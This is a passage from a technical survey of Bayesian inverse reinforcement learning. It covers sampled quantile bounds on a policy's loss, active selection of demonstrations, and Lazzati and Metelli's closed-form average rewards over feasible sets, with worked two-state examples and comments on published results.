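           both averaged over the starting states
sort the losses from smallest to largest
report the k-th smallest
```

The target is a high quantile of the loss, such as the 95th percentile, which is called the value at risk in finance. The rank k is slightly higher than the quantile's own rank in the sample, to allow for sampling error. Brown and Niekum use the softmax likelihood and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. They require the absolute values of the weights to add up to one, which fixes the scale of the losses.

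The N losses are like one row of the loss matrix. The 2011 estimator uses the demonstrations to choose the policies in the rows, then uses the losses to compute the probability of each reward. Here the demonstrations determine the rewards in the columns, and the losses are used only to judge the policy. The row takes little computation because the sampler has already found the optimal values and π's value is linear in the feature weights.

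One could also weight the losses in a row by the reward probabilities from the 2011 estimator. In the two-state problem, "always stay" then has a loss of 0 with probability 0.552, 0.5 with probability 0.236 and 1 with probability 0.212. The 95th percentile of the loss is 1, but the median is 0. Under the softmax posterior after five observations of staying in A, the median is 1. The 2011 estimator's bias toward indifference therefore makes policies look safer than they are.

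### Deriving the bound from the binomial distribution

Let v be the true q-quantile of the loss under the posterior. If the loss has a continuous distribution, each independent sample falls below v with probability q, so the number of samples below v has a binomial distribution. The k-th smallest sample is at least v exactly when no more than k − 1 samples fall below v. The probability of this is

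P(k-th smallest ≥ v) = Σ from i = 0 to k − 1 of C(N, i) qⁱ(1 − q)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N samples. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the loss distribution.

The largest sample fails as a bound only if all N samples fall below v, which has probability qᴺ. To bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, we need 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so 59 independent samples are enough. Bounding the 99th percentile with the same confidence takes 299. With more samples, we can get a tighter bound by using a lower-ranked sample, such as the second largest of 93 for the 95th percentile.

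Brown and Niekum run the chain for 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, which leaves 495 samples. They approximate the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. For the 95th percentile, their formula selects the 478th smallest loss, which gives 93.8% confidence, while the exact calculation selects the 479th, which gives 96.2%. The difference is small, but the exact calculation is just as easy. Their printed sum also runs from 1 to j instead of from 0 to j − 1. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) print the correct sum in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

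### Tests on grids and a driving simulator

The main experiments used 200 random 9 × 9 grids with γ = 0.9. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. In one experiment, the policy came from an older algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, for which Syed and Schapire had proved a worst-case bound using Hoeffding's inequality. The first two rows below show how far the sampled bounds exceeded the true loss on average, and the last two show the Hoeffding bound itself.

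| | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Hoeffding bound, as printed | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |
| Hoeffding bound, recalculated | 102 | 46 | 34 |

The 95th-percentile bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of trials, and the 99th-percentile bound was in all of them. The printed Hoeffding figures match the paper's formula only with a discount of γ = 0.95 and a confidence of 5%, whereas the last row uses the stated discount of 0.9 and 95% confidence. Brown and Niekum report that the Hoeffding bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, but the corrected number is about 11,800.

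Even after the correction, the Hoeffding bound is more than a hundred times looser, but it is a weak baseline. Rewards in these grids differ by at most 1 between cells, so no policy can lose more than 10, and the Hoeffding bound stays above 10 until there are about 104 demonstrations. It also gives a different kind of guarantee, one that holds for every allowed reward without assuming a prior or a softmax model.

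A stronger baseline compares the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator and the policy collect. If the demonstrator is optimal, the largest difference across features is the most the policy could lose under any allowed weights. Brown and Niekum compared this bound with their own in a driving simulator, using one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

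| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 95th-percentile bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because this driver preferred the right lane, while the demonstrator changed lanes at random. Collisions are rarer than lane positions, so they affect the feature totals less. The posterior gives little probability to rewards under which avoiding cars is pointless, and the sampled bound ranks all three policies correctly.

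### What the confidence level leaves out

The 95% confidence covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. If the prior and likelihood are correct, the true reward is like one more draw from the posterior. The true loss is then no greater than the k-th smallest of N independently sampled losses with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is 96.4% for the 478th of 495. The observed 98% is consistent with this, but the grids were a favourable test because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution as the prior.

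A wrong likelihood can make the bound fail. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, bounds computed with c = 50 were often below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound. Brown and Niekum removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, which may have made the noise more harmful, because nine correct choices and one mistake in the same state would count as one of each.

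The bound also depends on the prior. Brown and Niekum's companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), leaves open which prior is best. It also notes that the softmax likelihood tends to favour shaped rewards, which could be a problem when the true reward is sparse.

Dependence between samples makes the stated confidence too high. Keeping every 20th step of the chain reduces the dependence but may not remove it. If the 495 samples carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the 479th smallest loss would bound the 95th percentile with roughly 78% confidence instead of 96%. Restoring 95% confidence would require using about the 490th smallest. With fewer than 59 effective samples, even the largest loss would not give a bound at that confidence. This correction doesn't help if the chain has never reached some plausible rewards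 under which the policy does badly, because the samples give no indication that those rewards exist.

Faster approximations such as QVIRL can supply independent samples, but a quantile bound needs the approximate posterior to be accurate in its tails. Bajgar and colleagues tested this by choosing policies to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of rewards. Compared with planning for the mean reward, this method raised the average from 59.9 to 62.1 with ValueWalk's samples, but only from 49.0 to 49.7 with QVIRL's. They think the gap between ValueWalk and QVIRL suggests that QVIRL represents the tails less accurately.

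### When there are enough demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues use the bound to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. They divide the policy's loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V* − V(π)) / (V* − V(random))

A value of 0.3 means the policy loses 30% as much as random behaviour would. Scaling the reward does not change this ratio, so a nearly constant reward no longer makes every policy look good. The robot checks the upper bound on the 95th percentile after every demonstration and stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. The 95% confidence about sampling error applies to each check separately, not to the whole sequence.

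In simulations, the rule detected when the robot had enough demonstrations with more than 95% accuracy until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in a grid and a driving task, with a threshold of 0.3. The robot stopped after seeing actions in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task. Two simpler rules, one based on whether the policy had stopped changing and the other on whether it matched held-out demonstrations, required between 45% and 69%. Participants also gave the resulting policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

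### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A robot may need fewer demonstrations if it can choose where they start. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) presents ActiveVaR, a method in which the robot computes the value at risk separately for each state and asks what to do in the state where it is highest. The robot stops asking when the highest value at risk falls below a threshold. In one type of grid with few informative states, asking about random states took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

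*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* constructs a case where this rule queries the less useful of two states. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action gives 10 and the other −10. The robot doesn't know which action is which in either state. When γ is above 0.8, a policy can lose the most starting from the first state, so ActiveVaR queries that state. But most of this loss comes from the choice in the second state. With γ = 0.9 and both starting states equally likely, the expected loss is 10.5. Learning the right action in the first state reduces it to 9.5, while learning the right action in the second reduces it to 1.

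Two other heuristics fail because they measure uncertainty about the wrong thing:

- Kweon and colleagues' rule asks where the expert's action is hardest to predict. In a "jail" state where every action has the same effect, a softmax expert acts at random. The rule keeps asking about this state forever and learns nothing.
- Lopes and colleagues' rule asks where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. It can choose a state where the best action is already known and only the size of its advantage is unclear.

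The numerical example against the second rule is less convincing. In that example, the best action is better by 4 or 6, so with c = 2 the expert picks it with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994. In the paper's experiments, the rule sorts probabilities into ten ranges. Both values fall in the same range, so the rule would no longer rank that state higher.

The paper's alternative, PAC-EIG, aims for a "probably approximately correct" policy, meaning one whose loss from the starting states is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the current posterior. With δ = 0.05, the 95th percentile of the loss must be at most ε. PAC-EIG compares the policy's action with every alternative, assuming optimal actions afterwards, and sorts the alternatives into those that are no better, slightly better or better by at least (1 − γ)ε. It then requests the demonstration that should provide the most information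 about these categories.

The convergence proof has four steps:

1. If a policy's total loss is at least ε, its action in some state must be worse than the best one by at least (1 − γ)ε, because discounting limits how much small losses can add up.
2. If no policy meets the criterion, there is a state where the current policy's action is this bad with probability at least δ/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.
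3. The current policy always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a reasonable chance that this action is right. A softmax expert would behave differently in the two cases, so watching the expert in that state provides at least a minimum amount of information.
4. The initial uncertainty about the categories is finite, so this can't continue forever.

For |A| actions, the expected number of requests is at most

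4 ln 3 × |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ[1 − exp(−c(1 − γ)ε)]²)

The bound shows that the method can't get stuck as in the jail example, but it is far too loose for planning how many requests to make. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, c = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion requests. In the paper's experiments on 10 × 10 grids with these settings and two possible starting states, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the criterion within 50 requests. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR on these grids. On 8 × 8 grids where every state was a possible start, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods, so its failure in the two-state example may matter little in practice.

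All these rules choose a state within one environment, so they can't separate rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Changing the transition probabilities can separate such rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses among several environments with the same reward. It first tries each in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

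Their guarantee uses a single estimate of a reward that is linear in known features, rather than a posterior. After the initial phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. A new environment may add an error that more demonstrations can't reduce, if good behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. A wrong assumption about the expert adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

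In tests with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The version with the initial phase that the proof requires took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The active rule often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

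## Averaging over compatible rewards without sampling

Finding the policy with the lowest expected loss requires only the average reward, not the whole distribution over rewards needed to bound a policy's loss. Lazzati and Metelli show that this average has a simple formula under a suitable prior. They want to transfer an expert's behaviour to a new environment, where actions may have different effects or some states may be off limits.

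### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward compatible with a given policy under a stated model of behaviour. To describe it, Lazzati and Metelli use the advantage of an action, adv(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for a worse one. In these terms, the inverse Bellman equation becomes

ρ(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + adv(s, a)

where V is the optimal value function. Suppose an optimal expert visits every state and always picks the same action in each. A reward then belongs to the feasible set if the expert's action has an advantage of zero in every state and no other action has a positive one. The values V(s) can be any numbers.

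For a softmax expert, the action probabilities determine the advantages. The ratio of two action probabilities is the exponential of c times the difference in their Q*. Comparing each action with the most likely one therefore gives

adv(s, a) = (1/c) ln[π(a | s) / max over b of π(b | s)]

If c = 4 and the expert picks the better of two actions 88.1% of the time, the other action has an advantage of −0.5. Only the state values remain free, so this feasible set has one dimension per state, compared with one per state-action pair for an optimal expert.

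If the expert never visits some states, any action could be optimal there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this ambiguity is often harmless, because all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome. But in a new environment, two rewards from the same feasible set can make opposite behaviour optimal.

### Why the average reward is enough

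Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value from the starting state is the sum of d(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. Since d doesn't depend on the reward, the value is linear in the reward, and a policy's average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward ρ̄. Its expected loss is therefore

average of V*(ρ) − V(π, ρ̄)

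The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is the one optimal for ρ̄. Ramachandran and Amir make the same argument for the posterior mean. Lazzati and Metelli apply it to problems with a limit on some expected cost, where it still holds because the limit doesn't depend on the unknown reward.

The argument does not cover a high quantile of the loss or the average of the policy loss ℓ, because neither the quantile nor the largest gap over states used in ℓ is linear in the reward.

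### The bias of a box prior

The feasible set is unbounded, so averaging over it requires a prior that limits the rewards. The common prior mentioned earlier is uniform over a box, with all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely.

To see the bias in this prior, take the earlier two-state problem with γ = 0.5, and let each of the four state-action pairs have its own reward. Staying in A forever is worth 2ρ(A, stay), while moving to B and staying there is worth ρ(A, move) + ρ(B, stay). "Always stay" is optimal if the first quantity is at least as large as the second, and if the same holds with A and B exchanged. Integrating over the box gives the share of rewards that make each policy optimal:

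| Policy | Share of the box |
|---|---|
| Always stay | 13.9% |
| Go to A | 28.7% |
| Go to B | 28.7% |
| Always move | 28.7% |

"Always stay" has a smaller share because it requires the two rewards for staying to be fairly similar. If one is much higher, the agent should leave the state with the lower reward. Suppose an analyst uses this prior, assumes the agent is optimal and sees it stay in A. "Go to A" then has a probability of 67% and "always stay" 33%, although the demonstration contains no information about behaviour in B.

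Lazzati and Metelli prove that the bias exists using a different environment, in which the agent can leave the first state but not the second. As γ approaches 1, one of the environment's four deterministic policies is optimal for a sixth of the box instead of a quarter. They also find a bias for softmax experts. Averaging over random transition probabilities removes the bias for optimal experts but not for softmax ones.

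### Bounding values and advantages instead

Their replacement prior is uniform over rewards whose optimal values and advantages lie within fixed bounds. For an optimal expert, each advantage lies between −C₂ and 0, and each value between −C₁k and C₁k, where

k = det(I − γP)^(−1/S)

S is the number of states. As in ValueWalk, converting values and advantages into rewards multiplies volumes by det(I − γP). Widening the range of each of the S values by a factor of k multiplies the volume by k^S, which cancels the determinant, so every deterministic policy has a feasible set of the same volume.

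In the two-state problem, the determinant is 0.25 for "always stay", 0.5 for "go to A" and "go to B", and 0.75 for "always move". The corresponding limits on the values are 2C₁, 1.41C₁ and 1.15C₁, and each policy's share becomes 25%. Softmax experts don't need this adjustment, because the conversion factor is the same for every policy.

The prior is neutral only in the environment used to construct it. In one of the paper's examples, with C₁ = C₂ = 1 and γ close to 1, the prior assigns about 40% probability to one policy and 60% to the other after the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli present the prior as a mathematical tool and don't assume that experts' rewards follow it.

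### The closed-form averages

For an optimal expert, the average takes only a few steps to derive. The values are spread evenly around zero, so they average to zero. The advantage of every action the expert rejects is spread evenly between −C₂ and 0, so it averages −C₂/2. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and −C₂/2 for any other. Adding C₂/2 and then dividing by it doesn't change which policies are best, and gives

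- 1 for the expert's action in a visited state
- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/|A| for every action in an unvisited state, where |A| is the number of actions

The last value arises because each action is optimal in an unvisited state for the same share of the compatible rewards.

For a softmax expert who visits every state, the average reward, multiplied by c, is

ρ̄(s, a) = ln[π(a | s) / max over b of π(b | s)]

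Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with these averages in the original environment gives a policy optimal under the expert's true reward, provided the model of behaviour is correct.

They also cover maximum-entropy experts, who maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. For these experts, the average is ln π(a | s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives the same formula without a prior. Under this model, all compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping, which changes every policy's value by the same amount. The logarithm of the expert's policy therefore gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the original environment. The paper uses this to construct confidence intervals for such differences.

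### How many demonstrations the formula needs

For a deterministic expert, one visit to a state reveals the expert's choice there. Take N demonstrations, each with at least as many steps as there are states, and let p be the chance that a single demonstration reaches the least accessible of the m states the expert can visit. All N demonstrations miss a given state with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Adding these probabilities over the m states shows that the estimate is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if

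N ≥ ln(m/δ) / p

With 20 states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 60 demonstrations are enough. However, the algorithm gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated action, so if the expert makes a mistake even once, that mistake gets the same reward as the intended action.

A softmax expert requires far more data, because the formula depends on the logarithms of small probabilities. If every action has a probability of at least q, the theorem guarantees an error of at most e in every reward when

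N ≥ 33 ln²(8S|A|/δ) / (p e² q)

With four actions, e = 0.1, q = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the bound is about 59 million demonstrations. This is loose, since a standard error of 0.1 for one action with probability 0.05 requires only around 20,000.

The published proof doesn't quite establish this theorem. It bounds the error in the reward by 2/q times the error in the action probabilities, so the number of demonstrations should grow with 1/q², not 1/q. A Chernoff bound, which takes into account that estimates of small probabilities vary less, would restore the 1/q dependence with different constants.

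### Gridworld simulations

Lazzati and Metelli tested the averages on 10 × 10 grids with four arrow actions and a fifth for staying put. In the new environment, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction, and in some tests certain cells were off limits. They assumed the expert's policy was known exactly wherever the expert went.

One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. Planning with the average reward produced behaviour similar to a "mimic" policy, which matches the expert's discounted visits to states and actions as closely as possible. The mimic policy gives more weight to states where the expert spent more time, whereas the average reward treats all visited states equally. When an obstacle separated the agent from part of the expert's route, the mimic policy went around it even at γ = 0.9. A planner using the maximum-entropy average went to nearer states instead,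 and went around the obstacle only at γ = 0.99.

Copying the expert's actions directly and acting at random elsewhere often led to meaningless behaviour. A reward picked arbitrarily from the feasible set produced a policy that barely resembled the expert's.

For the softmax and maximum-entropy experts, the simulations used a minimum probability of one in a million and gave every action in an unvisited state a reward equal to its logarithm, about −14. The agent therefore returned quickly to states the expert had visited. A minimum of 1% would have made this reward only −4.6, so the strength of the incentive to return depends on the chosen minimum rather than on the demonstrations.

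These simulations show how the method behaves, but they don't measure its loss under a true reward.

### Replaying actions when their effects change

An agent that follows the formula largely repeats the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if a deterministic expert visited every state, the expert's policy is optimal for the average reward in any new environment without constraints. In that case, inferring the reward has no advantage over copying the expert's actions.

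This can be the opposite of what the expert wanted. For example, the expert in the two-state problem might prefer A and demonstrate "stay" in A and "move" in B. If the two actions then swap effects, the average reward is still 1 for "stay" in A, which now takes the agent to B, and 1 for "move" in B, which now keeps it there. The agent earns the maximum average reward at every step but stays in B once it gets there.

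Under this prior, replaying still minimises the expected loss. For every compatible reward that favours being in A, reversing the signs of the values gives an equally likely one that favours B. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state would resolve the problem, because every compatible reward would then assign A at least as much value as B.

Lazzati and Metelli designed the method for cases where no such knowledge is available. They acknowledge that earlier researchers considered the reward ln π(a | s), found that it could fail in new environments, and added assumptions to avoid this. *BC-IRL* reports a related weakness in maximum-entropy methods, whose learned rewards overfit the demonstrations and give poor guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover.

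### The 2011 estimator as the threshold approaches zero

The definitions imply a close relationship between Lazzati and Metelli's averages and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's estimator, though Lazzati and Metelli don't compare the two. As ε approaches zero, R(ε, π) shrinks to the rewards under which π is exactly optimal in every state. This is the feasible set of an optimal expert who follows π and visits every state. So if β puts nearly all its probability close to zero, the 2011 estimator averages over one feasible set for each policy in the policy posterior.

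The estimator divides by λ(R(ε, π)), so a policy with a small feasible set has as much influence on the average as one with a large set. This removes the box's bias between policies. For example, if the four deterministic policies have equal prior probabilities, seeing the agent stay in A leaves "always stay" and "go to A" at 50% each, even if λ is uniform over the box.

The average within each feasible set still depends on λ. For "go to A", the two priors give:

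| Prior on rewards | Stay in A | Move from A | Move from B | Stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the box | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.05 | −0.36 |
| Bounded values and advantages, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The box average has a mean reward across the two actions of about 0.16 in A and −0.16 in B, so it favours being in A. The other average has the same mean reward in both states and rewards only the choice of action.

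If λ is uniform over Lazzati and Metelli's set, each policy contributes 1 for its own action and 0 for the others. The estimator's mean reward for an action is then the posterior probability that the demonstrator would take it. Lazzati and Metelli prove a related result for unequal weights on policies. Their proof implies that the formula for unvisited states should use the weight of policies that take the action, but the printed formula uses the weight of those that don't.

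This correspondence requires deterministic policies. Policies drawn from a Dirichlet posterior are exactly optimal only under rewards that make every action optimal. With λ uniform over the box, these rewards average to zero for every state and action. The estimate from Karlsson's version of the estimator would therefore not depend on the demonstrations in this limit.

### Recovering the spread

The closed-form average doesn't show how much the compatible rewards differ. In the two-state problem, C₁ = C₂ = 3 is enough for the new prior to include the whole box. For an expert who goes to A, the reward for moving from B then has a standard deviation of 2.7 before rescaling, while the average gap between the expert's action and the alternative is only 1.5. Once the policy is known, more demonstrations wouldn't reduce this standard deviation.

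The spread is easy to recover for a deterministic expert, although Lazzati and Metelli don't do so. One can pick an action at random in each unvisited state, draw the values and advantages uniformly within their bounds, and convert them into a reward with the formula for the feasible set. This gives independent samples without MCMC or planning. Bounding a policy's loss in a new environment with these samples would still require solving one planning problem per sample, because the optimal values there depend on the new transition probabilities.
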